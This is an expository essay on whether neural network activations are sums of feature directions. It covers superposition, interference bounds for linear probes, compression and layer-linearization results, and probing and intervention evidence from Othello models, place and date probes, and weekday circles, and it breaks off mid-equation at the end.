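# Whether neural network activations are linear, and how compression can test it

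## What it means for activations to be linear

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each list is a sum of fixed directions, one for every property of the input that the network represents. Many of the tools researchers use to look inside language models rely on this being at least roughly true. Engineers who compress networks to make them cheaper to run must also assume some structure in the activations, and a method based on the wrong structure will lose information. Compression results are therefore evidence about the hypothesis, but they need careful interpretation.

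### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer then produces d numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768, and in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model it is 16,384. An activation vector is a point in a space with d dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of d numbers that one can scale up or down.

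Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both read the stream and add their output to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream after any layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the attention modules and feed-forward blocks have added so far.

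That sum follows from the architecture, so it holds even for an untrained transformer with random weights. The linear representation hypothesis concerns a different sum, whose terms are features. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as whether the text is about tennis.

### The hypothesis as an equation

For an input x, the hypothesis says that

f(x) = z1(x)a1 + z2(x)a2 + … + zM(x)aM

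Here f(x) is the activation vector at one chosen layer, and M is the number of features. Each zi(x) is a single number, the value of feature i for this input. For example, it could be 1 if the text is about tennis, 0 if it isn't, or something in between. Each ai is a vector of d numbers, the direction for feature i, and it stays the same for every input. The formula is essentially the one in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), which treats a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, so a feature exists whether or not some network represents it. M can be larger than d, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and the features are in superposition. Superposition is workable because of a further assumption that only a few of the zi are nonzero for any one text.

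Every activation vector from every network satisfies the equation if we let M equal d, zi be the vector's i-th coordinate and ai be the i-th axis. The equation is therefore a substantive claim only if we restrict what counts as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. They considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron (a single coordinate of a layer). They had the third in mind, but were not strongly committed to it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) ask authors to state which feature, model, layer and dataset each claim is about, because otherwise the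 claim cannot be refuted.

### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back at least to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied the vectors that language networks had learned for words. They found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if there were a gender direction that one could add or subtract. The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

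In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear probes on image-recognition networks. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a labelled feature, such as the presence of a cat, from activation vectors. Their probes performed better at deeper layers. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, later combined the idea that features are directions in activation space with the idea of superposition. Lee and colleagues found two new papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

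A network's arithmetic also gives a reason to expect features to lie along directions. Most of that arithmetic consists of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. Elhage and colleagues argue that this neuron can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, but not if it is encoded nonlinearly. Because this argument is about efficiency, it makes linear codes likely but doesn't rule out others.

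### Claims that are easy to confuse

The word "linear" describes the step from features to activations. The step from the input to the features is usually very nonlinear. For example, you can't tell whether a paragraph is sarcastic from a weighted sum of its letters. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) likewise defines a feature as an often highly nonlinear pattern in the data, and the activation vector as a linear combination of feature vectors. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with networks being nonlinear.

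The hypothesis also varies in scope. In the strong form, as Lee and colleagues state it, all the features that a network uses lie along linear directions, whereas in the weak form some do. Many examples support the weak form, but it predicts little about the next feature one looks at because it claims only that some features are linear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models, but grants that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. If that is right, the question is how much of an activation vector directions account for, and how many directions that takes.

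Some features need more than one number to describe them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days of the week around a circle. A circle spans a plane, so scaling a single direction can't trace the cycle from Monday through Sunday and back to Monday. In this debate, "one-dimensional" describes the feature, not the number of entries in the activation vector. The two are easy to mix up, and the post *One dimensional vs multi dimensional features* is by someone who mixed them up.

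The equation fits the circle if the weekday has two terms, one for its horizontal position and one for its vertical position. The sum is then exact again, but we have to accept "the horizontal position of Tuesday" as a feature. Alternatively, each day can have its own direction. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) notes that Monday is still a linearly separable point even if the days as a whole are not one-dimensional. The two coordinates and the seven directions describe the same seven points, but they compress differently.

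The last distinction is between storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly. Linear accessibility is the claim that for each feature there is a probe vector bi whose dot product with f(x) is close to zi(x). This can hold even when feature directions overlap. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A text with cat at 2 and happy at 3 has the activation vector (5, 3). The probe (1, −1) gives 5 − 3 = 2, the right value for cat, and the probe (0, 1) gives 3, the right value for happy. Exact reading only requires each probe to be at right angles to the other feature's direction, as both are here.

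When there are more features than dimensions, some probe bi must have a nonzero dot product with another feature's direction aj, so feature j shifts the reading of feature i whenever it is active. Garg and colleagues call this interference. Interference stays tolerable if few features are active at once, but keeping it small takes more dimensions than just storing the features. A network could therefore satisfy the equation while a linear probe fails to read some of its features.

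### A linear code and a linear computation

The discussion so far concerns activation vectors at a single layer. How a network computes one layer from the previous one is a separate question, and readers can easily mistake striking results about that computation for evidence about how activations encode information.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known result of this kind in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They collected the activation vectors of many tokens at two consecutive layers, centred both sets and scaled each to the same overall size. They then found the matrix that best maps the first set to the second. Their linearity score is 1 minus the remaining squared error, and transformers scored about 0.99.

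Much of that number comes from the residual stream. Each layer adds a fairly small update to a large running vector, so the activations before and after the layer are nearly alike. If the update is a tenth the size of the resulting stream, predicting "no change" leaves a relative squared error of 0.01, and the score is at least 0.99 however nonlinear the update is. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the earlier layer's vector and scored only the update, linearity fell considerably.

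Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, later tested the updates themselves by fitting the best linear map, plus a constant, to every feed-forward block of three small models. In GPT-2, the map's R², the share of the output's variance it explains on text held back from the fit, ranged from 0.996 at one block to 0.22 at another. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2, but a quite different pattern of R² across its blocks. Replacing the second feed-forward block with its linear fit raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. So training, rather than architecture, determines how linear a block is.

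Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, made the same replacement one layer at a time in six models. The replacements raised perplexity by between 0.38% and 513%. Whether a token needed the nonlinear computation depended on its context, so a list of "difficult" tokens from one set of Wikipedia articles had almost no predictive value on another.

Engineers have turned this tolerance into savings:

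- Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, cut a run of consecutive blocks out of Llama 2 7B and fitted one linear map to stand in for them. The model was a quarter smaller and kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score with no retraining. The damage was uneven, though: accuracy on CHID, a test of Chinese idioms, fell from 41.6% to 25.2%.
- Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, replaced only attention modules. With 12 of them replaced, a model with 8 billion parameters ran 32% faster and lost less than 1% in accuracy.
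- Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, worked with single neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so a neuron whose input is always positive computes a plain weighted sum, and one can multiply its weights into the next layer and delete it. In 61 small classifiers they found no neuron whose weights guaranteed this. Removing neurons that were merely active most of the time still shrank the models to a quarter of their size, and the majority lost no accuracy.

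A comparison by Erdogan and colleagues suggests that little of this success is due to linearity. Mistral-7B, another language model, averaged 70.2 on their benchmarks. Replacing 12 attention modules with linear maps lowered the average to 68.3, and deleting 12 attention modules by an earlier method lowered it to 66.5. Most of the performance that the linear maps appear to preserve therefore remains when the modules are deleted, at least on these benchmarks. Replacing 12 whole blocks lowered the average to 49.4.

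Errors also compound when several blocks are replaced. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that replacing the last block of Mistral 7B added only 1.71 to perplexity, while replacing five blocks in sequence added 151, because each replacement changes the activations that the next map receives. Fitting one map across several consecutive blocks, as in *ReplaceMe*, probably avoids some of this.

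Even if a linear map could replace a layer exactly, that would not show that features are directions. For example, the identity map exactly replaces a layer that passes its input along unchanged, whether the activation vectors hold sums of directions, circles, or an unreadable code. Similarly, a layer could compute "tomorrow" by rotating a circle of weekdays by one step. Rotation is a linear map, but the weekday is represented by a position on the circle rather than by a single direction.

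Activations can also be linear when the computation that produces them is not. Suppose two features, z1 and z2, are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal chance, and the next layer writes along a third direction whether exactly one of them is present. Two ReLU neurons can compute this as ReLU(z1 + z2) − 2·ReLU(z1 + z2 − 1). The activation vectors are exact sums of feature directions both before and after this layer. Yet the best linear map from the two old features to the new one explains none of its variance, because neither old feature is correlated with the new one. Layer replacement measures how much a layer does beyond a linear map, so testing the hypothesis requires examining the activation vectors themselves.

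### Why compression is a test

Compressing an activation vector means storing it in fewer numbers or fewer bits and rebuilding it approximately later. No method can do this well for arbitrary vectors. Each method relies on the vectors having a certain structure, so a poor reconstruction means they lack that structure. Four families of methods each rely on a different structure.

| Method | What it stores for each vector | The bet |
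|---|---|---|
| Low-rank projection | Coordinates along a few directions, the same few for every input | All vectors lie close to one shared subspace |
| Sparse dictionary | Which few directions it uses, out of many, and how much of each | Each vector is a sum of a few directions from a large stock |
| Zeroing coordinates | The large coordinates and their positions | Only a few neurons matter for any one input |
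| Rounding (quantization) | Every coordinate, with fewer bits | Small errors do little harm; no assumption about meaning |

The standard low-rank method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which the vectors vary most. A dictionary is a learned set of directions, called atoms, and usually has more than d of them. Of the four assumptions, the one behind the dictionary is closest to the usual form of the hypothesis, in which there are many features but only a few are active at once.

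Zeroing coordinates makes sense only if the axes mean something. They may inside a feed-forward block, because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Nothing comparable singles out the axes of the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out for word vectors, one could apply an invertible linear map to the whole space, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates.

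The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which equals 1 minus R². It is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors over many activation vectors, divided by the sum of the vectors' squared distances from their mean. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than replacing every vector with the mean.

Compression can badly damage a model's predictions even when the FVU is low. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports an experiment in which eight of 768 principal components held 95% of the variance, giving an FVU of 0.05, but keeping only those eight raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Large values dominate the sum of squares, but the later layers may need information carried by small ones. Whipp found a related problem in GPT-2, where one output coordinate had about 100 times the median variance, enough to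 inflate R² by itself. A fair test therefore measures both the reconstruction error and the effect of compression on the model's predictions.

### Three directions in a plane

A small example of superposition shows how PCA's assumption differs from the dictionary's. It has d = 2 and three features, whose directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart: a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and a3 = (−0.5, −0.866). Exactly one feature is active on each input, always with the value 1, and each feature is active on a third of the inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw triangles, among other arrangements, emerge in small networks with more features than dimensions.

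The three vectors average to zero and each has squared length 1, so the total variance is 1. Along the horizontal axis the variance is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5. Along the vertical axis it is (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the variance is also 0.5 along every other direction in the plane. PCA with one component therefore leaves an FVU of 0.5 whichever way the component points. A dictionary with three atoms, using one atom per vector, rebuilds every vector exactly, so its FVU is 0.

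The comparison slightly favors the dictionary because both methods store one coefficient per vector, but the dictionary must also record which of its three atoms it used, which takes about 1.6 bits. PCA would also reach zero error with a second component, since a plane has only two dimensions. In a real model, however, thousands of features may spread over all d dimensions. PCA then needs nearly d components, while the dictionary still needs only as many atoms per vector as there are active features.

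The dictionary's success here also depends on sparsity. If features 1 and 2 are active together, the activation vector is a1 + a2 = (0.5, 0.866), which equals −a3. If all three are active, the vector is zero, the same as when none is. Features interfere even when only one is active. The dot product with a1 is 1 when feature 1 is active and −0.5 when either of the others is, so detecting feature 1 from the raw dot product requires discarding negative values.

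We can't tell from an FVU of zero what the three vectors represent. They could be three separate features, one feature with three possible values, or three points on a circle whose other points never appeared in the data, and the dictionary would reconstruct them perfectly in each case.

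## How many features fit in one activation vector

A space with d dimensions has room for far more than d nearly perpendicular directions. The number of features that fit in an activation vector therefore depends on how much overlap is tolerable, which depends on how one reads the features back. Without a restriction on the reading method, there is no limit. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the number of dimensions alone doesn't bound the number of distinguishable messages if coordinates have unlimited precision. In principle, the decimals of a single coordinate could encode a million feature values.

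### Interference

Written out in full, the reading that a probe bi gives for feature i is

bi·f(x) = zi(x)(bi·ai) + the sum of zj(x)(bi·aj) over all other features j

This sum is the interference, and only active features contribute to it, so the number of features active at once, k, affects it much more than the total number M.

Elhage and colleagues saw this in small networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as a pentagon. If two features point in opposite directions, activating one produces a negative reading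 for the other, which the ReLU sets to zero. In a pentagon, activating a feature also produces positive readings for its neighbors, which makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Because the networks were tiny and the data synthetic, these results show that training can produce superposition, but not how much of it large models use.

### Reading with a nonlinear decoder

Signal-processing researchers had solved a version of this problem by 2006. Their method, compressed sensing, records a long list of numbers, most of them zero, as a much shorter list of weighted sums, and then reconstructs the original. Here the long list holds the M feature values, and the weighted sums are the d coordinates of the activation vector. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho proved that if d is at least of order k log(M/k), one can choose M directions that let a decoder exactly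 recover every combination of at most k active features.

The decoder, called basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values that produces the given activation vector and has the smallest sum of absolute values. It minimizes this sum instead of the number of active features, which is much harder to minimize directly.

The three directions in a plane from the earlier example add up to zero, so the vector (1, 0) equals (1 + t)a1 + t·a2 + t·a3 for every number t. The absolute values of the coefficients sum to |1 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit correctly returns feature 1 alone. It fails when features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, because a1 + a2 = −a3 and a single value of −1 has a smaller absolute sum than two values of 1. If we require feature values to be nonnegative, we exclude that answer, and basis pursuit correctly returns features 1 and 2.

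No fixed set of weighted sums can do this, because the best value for one feature depends on what the other features could explain. A network would need several steps of computation to imitate it. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders of this general kind, but adds that it is unknown to what extent language models do so.

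### Reading with one dot product per feature

A neuron in the next layer starts with a single dot product. Garg and colleagues studied how many dimensions d are needed to read each feature's value this way. The designer can choose all the directions ai and probes bi freely, but every reading must be within some error ε of the true value, for every combination of at most k active features with values between −1 and 1. The paper proves that d of order k² log M is enough, and that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(M/k).

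So M can still grow exponentially with d when k is fixed. But linear reading requires d to grow roughly as k² instead of k.

The proof that k² log M is enough uses random directions. Each coordinate of each direction is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a coin flip, so every direction has length 1. The dot product of two directions is an average of d random signs, and the probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are about M²/2 pairs, so once d reaches about 4 ln(M)/μ², some outcome of the coin flips keeps every pair's dot product below μ in size. If μ = ε/k and each direction serves as its own probe, at most k features interfere, each by less than ε/k, so the total error is below ε.

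The lower bound is harder because the probes may differ from the directions. It runs as follows:

1. Write all the products bi·aj in a table with M rows and M columns. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table's rank, meaning the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d, because it comes from vectors with d coordinates.
2. The mathematician Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore exceed ε/k in size.
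3. One large entry does little damage, so Garg and colleagues apply Alon's bound to every subset of M/(4k + 1) features. Each such subset must contain an interfering pair.
4. Draw a graph that links every interfering pair. Turán's theorem says how many links a graph needs if every subset of a given size is to contain one. Here it needs at least 2kM, so some probe interferes strongly with at least 2k other features.
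5. At least k of those 2k interfere in the same direction. If exactly those k features are active, the error exceeds ε, which contradicts the requirement.

A bias and an activation function don't help much with this guarantee. Suppose a neuron computes a dot product, adds a constant, and applies an increasing function such as a sigmoid. If its output separates the inputs with a feature from those without it, then a cutoff on the dot product separates them too. Garg and colleagues proved that the same lower bound holds when features are either on or off and a cutoff detects them, as long as k is below √M.

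The bounds limit the products bi·aj but not ai·aj, so feature directions can overlap, as those for "cat" and "happy" did earlier. Garg and colleagues give a more extreme construction. A slightly simplified version starts with nearly orthogonal unit vectors ci and appends two coordinates to each, (3, 0) to form the feature's direction ai and (0, 3) to form its probe bi. The appended coordinates contribute nothing to bi·aj, so the readings don't change. But any two feature directions now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while a feature's direction and its own probe have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. High similarity between two feature directions is therefore not evidence that their readings will interfere. If all directions and probes must have length close to 1, each probe must nearly match its feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly orthogonal.

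### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a language model has M = 1,000,000 features, k = 50 of them active at once, and activation vectors with d = 4,096 dimensions, a common width. Ignoring constant factors, nonlinear decoding needs about 500 dimensions, from the formula k ln(M/k). Linear decoding needs at least about 6,300, from (k²/ln k) ln(M/k), and about 34,500 is enough, from k² ln M. The model is therefore wide enough for basis pursuit, which is a nonlinear decoder, but apparently not for linear probes that must work on every combination of active features.

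These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the constants can be large. The coin-flip proof shows that 4k² ln(M)/ε² dimensions are sufficient, which is about 550,000 for an allowed error ε of 0.5. That is more than half the number needed to give every feature its own dimension.

An activation vector has more than enough bits to record which features are active. There are about 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 features from a million, so specifying one choice takes about 782 bits. A vector with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. The difficulty is in recovering the features with only a linear readout.

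### The typical input

The quadratic bound covers the worst combination of active features, but most combinations cause far less interference. The dot product of two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, here 1/64. If k = 50 other features are active with value 1, their contributions to a reading vary in sign and largely cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of about √(k/d), or 0.11, compared with a signal of 1.

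In the worst case, the active features are the ones that overlap most with the probe. Among a million random directions, the top 50 overlap with a given probe by about 0.064 each, so together they shift the reading by 3.2, more than three times the signal. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes interference as growing like √k for random sets of k active features, but like k if an adversary who knows the directions picks the set.

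Li and colleagues also derived a sharp threshold for random directions and a random set of on/off features. Linear probes that share one cutoff read every feature correctly, with high probability, once d passes about 2k(√ln k + √ln(M − k))². The formula is exact only in the limit of large k, but in our example it gives about 3,200 dimensions, so 4,096 is enough. For basis pursuit, a nonlinear decoder, they cite a threshold of about 2k ln(M/k) on typical inputs without negative values, which comes to 990 dimensions. Linear probes therefore need only about three times as many dimensions in this example, and the ratio shrinks as M grows relative to k.

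At these sizes, with a cutoff of 0.5, about three of the million inactive features will exceed the cutoff by chance on a typical input. Raising it to 0.65 reduces false alarms to about one in 500 inputs, but also causes an active feature to be missed on roughly 3% of inputs.

Reading a feature's exact value takes many more dimensions than telling whether it is on or off. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* proves that a dimension d of order (k log M)/ε² is enough for any set of k active features fixed before the directions are drawn, where ε is the allowed error. By its formula, about 7,000 dimensions are enough for all million readings to be within 0.5 of the truth with 95% probability, and 175,000 are enough for an error of 0.1. These figures are sufficient rather than necessary, and somewhat pessimistic, but a model with 4,096 dimensions and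 random directions clearly can't give linear access to a million precise values.

### From theorems to real networks

Ordinary text is unlikely to activate the 50 features that most disturb a given probe, so the worst-case bound is probably a poor guide to average performance. It is more relevant to inputs designed to cause errors, and Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs. The bound also assumes that all M features must be readable at once. As Garg and colleagues note, a next layer with a few thousand neurons has only one probe per neuron, so it can't extract a million features individually.

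The typical-case results use a different idealization, that directions and active sets are random. There is some evidence for random directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined four families of open language models and found that the squared overlaps between representation vectors shrink in proportion to 1/d, as they would for random directions. But they compared the vectors of vocabulary tokens, which are at best a stand-in for the features inside a network. For unit vectors, no arrangement has a mean squared overlap much below that of random directions. With a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible mean is less than half a percent below the random value.

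Training can still reduce interference below the level expected from random directions by arranging which features overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that features which rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little interference. Features that often occur together may even benefit from similar directions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which strengthen each other's readings when their directions are similar. In an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July", however, the Christmas direction also increases the reading for December. Average interference may therefore be lower than √(k/d) on familiar text and higher on unfamiliar text.

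All of these results also assume that at most k features are active and that the rest are exactly zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) needs the same assumption to prove that a sufficiently efficient dictionary is unique. In a real network, many of the remaining features may instead have small nonzero values. If each of the million inactive features in our example had a value of 0.01, together they would add interference with a standard deviation of 0.01·√(M/d), or 0.16, which is more than the 0.11 from the 50 active features. Basis pursuit can still recover the values approximately when the deviations from zero are small, with an error that grows in proportion to them. Nobody knows k or M for a large language model, or how small its "inactive" values are, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative.

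Basis pursuit also requires knowing the directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) notes that this requirement is unrealistic for a trained network, so researchers must first learn the directions from data.

### When a linear probe fails

A failed linear readout can't refute linear representation if linear representation doesn't guarantee linear accessibility. Shi and colleagues give a minimal example in which two on/off features are stored linearly in one dimension, as h = z1 − z2. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the best linear prediction of z1 from h has an R² of exactly 0.5, however rare the features are. Applying a ReLU to h recovers z1 except when both features are active, which gives an R² of about 0.99 at p = 0.01.

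This is consistent with Garg and colleagues' finding that activation functions hardly help. Their bound concerns detecting whether each feature is on or off in every permitted combination, and here a cutoff of 0.5 on h does that as well as the ReLU, as long as the features are never active together. The ReLU does improve the estimate of a feature's value. So the same vector can fail a linear test scored by R² but almost always pass one scored by classification accuracy.

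In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this with synthetic data. They generated vectors by summing feature directions, using more directions than the vectors had dimensions. They then trained a linear probe to detect whether one feature exceeded 0.5, withholding certain combinations of features from the training data. On the withheld combinations, the probe was about 83% accurate in tests with up to 500 features. An iterative sparse decoder given the true directions, followed by a simple classifier, was about 97% accurate and stayed near that level with up to 10,000 features.

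Overlapping directions are only part of the reason the probe failed. If feature 1 always accompanies feature 2 in training, a probe can score well by detecting feature 2, and it then fails when they come apart. That could happen without any superposition. But the decoder's success on the same vectors proves that the information was there and that the code was linear, so the probe's failure would have been misleading as evidence against the hypothesis. (How much iterative solvers gain over linear encoders on real activations is a separate, empirical matter.)

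A failed probe is still some evidence against a feature being stored along a direction, and the formula for typical interference helps estimate how much. At d = 4,096 and k = 50, a probe along the feature's own direction should easily detect a feature of normal strength. Roughly 1,000 features would have to be active at once for interference to reach a standard deviation of about 0.5, at which a cutoff halfway between off and on misclassifies about one reading in six. If a well-trained probe fails on ordinary text in a model of that width, a researcher has to suppose that very many features are active, that the network stores this one only weakly, or that it doesn't store it along a direction at all.

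## Evidence from probes and interventions

Researchers use two methods to test whether a trained network stores a particular feature along a direction. The first is to train a linear probe and a more flexible, nonlinear probe on the same activation vectors and compare their performance. If the nonlinear probe does much better, the vectors contain information about the feature that the linear probe misses. The second is to intervene by changing the activation vector along the supposed direction while the network runs. If the network does store the feature along that direction, the output should change as though the feature itself had changed.

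Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a network forms a linear representation, which probes test, from whether the rest of the network uses it, which requires an intervention to establish. For example, a probe might predict a word's length just because the activation vector identifies the word, even if no later layer uses the length.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of about 40,000 places to Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three kinds of dates. Their nonlinear probe was a small network with 256 ReLU neurons.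 These are the R² scores on held-out names in the model with 70 billion parameters:

| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location, United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location, New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Death year of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

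The nonlinear probe did not beat the linear probe by more than 0.02 in any of the three model sizes. In the smallest model it did clearly worse on headlines, scoring 0.47 against the linear probe's 0.56, probably because it overfitted. So a small nonlinear probe finds little extra with this much data, though there may still be more to find.

It is less clear which features the probe reads. If the model had a separate direction for each country but none for latitude, a probe could still predict latitude well by weighting each country's direction by that country's latitude. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from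 0.07 to 0.16 for the excluded countries. The probe tended to place these countries in the right geographic direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, since a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders could produce the same result. The activations are linear in either case, but it is uncertain whether the terms of the sum are coordinates or regions.

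### The Othello board

Experiments with Othello show how much a probe's results depend on its labels. In this game, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves alone. Depending on the layer, a linear probe on the model's activations classified 62% to 75% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, while a nonlinear probe reached almost 99%.

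In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but changed the labels to "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. With these labels, a linear probe scored 91% at the earliest layer they tested and over 99% at the later ones.

The black/white probe failed because a disc's color depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. A network can therefore store both facts along directions, and a linear probe for color will still fail. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would score about 74% over a whole game, close to what the black/white probe achieved.

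Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. To flip a disc, they added the "mine" direction for its square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The intervention reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position. The earlier nonlinear method, which edits activations in many small gradient steps, left 0.12. For erasing a disc, addition left 0.02 errors per position, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method.

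The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network probably has a second way of finding them.

The probing result has held up. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical accuracies and a linear probe that works even on a one-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. Their result suggests that larger models also track the board, but not that they do so linearly.

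### Weekdays in a circle

Any two features plotted against each other make a picture in a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether the circle of weekdays is really a single feature. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if, after some rotation and shift of its coordinates, it satisfies either of two conditions:

- The coordinates split into statistically independent parts. Latitude and longitude may be an example.
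- The feature is a mixture of cases, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. An example is a set of dog breeds, each with its own direction and never active together.

Real data rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely each candidate met them. To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn a dictionary of vectors, called atoms, and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many similar atoms, so they grouped similar atoms into clusters and examined what each cluster reconstructed. In GPT-2, the two coordinates of the weekday circle shared at least 0.95 bits of information under every rotation, while independent coordinates would share none. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility out of 1,000 clusters.

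Seven exact points, one for each day, would not meet the strict definition. A line through any two of them is one-dimensional and contains two sevenths of the data, which makes the seven points a mixture. It therefore matters whether the circle also has points between the days. In Mistral 7B it does, since the vector for "very early" on a given day lies toward the previous day and the vector for "very late" lies toward the next.

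To test whether models use circular representations, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers fitted a linear map from the five largest principal components of the activations to positions on a circle. They then moved the activation vector to another day's position on the circle and set its components outside the circle's plane to their average values.

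The fit alone is weak evidence, because a linear map from five components would explain about five sixths of the variance in the seven days' positions on a circle even if the days had seven unrelated directions. The intervention is better evidence. In early layers, it changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector did, and usually more than replacing all five components and leaving the rest of the vector alone. At layer 8 of Mistral, the answer for the new day beat the original answer by an average of 2.58 logits, which are the model's raw scores for possible next tokens.

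The plane the SAE found worked slightly less well at layer 8, with a lead of 2.01, but transferred better. At layer 6 it gave a lead of 2.32, while the map fitted at layer 8 had essentially no effect. Engels and colleagues also tried positions inside and outside the circle that no weekday occupies, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

GPT-2 has the same circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have a clear geometric representation without being able to use it for the obvious task.

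Engels and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis needs a multi-dimensional form:

f(x) = V1z1(x) + V2z2(x) + …

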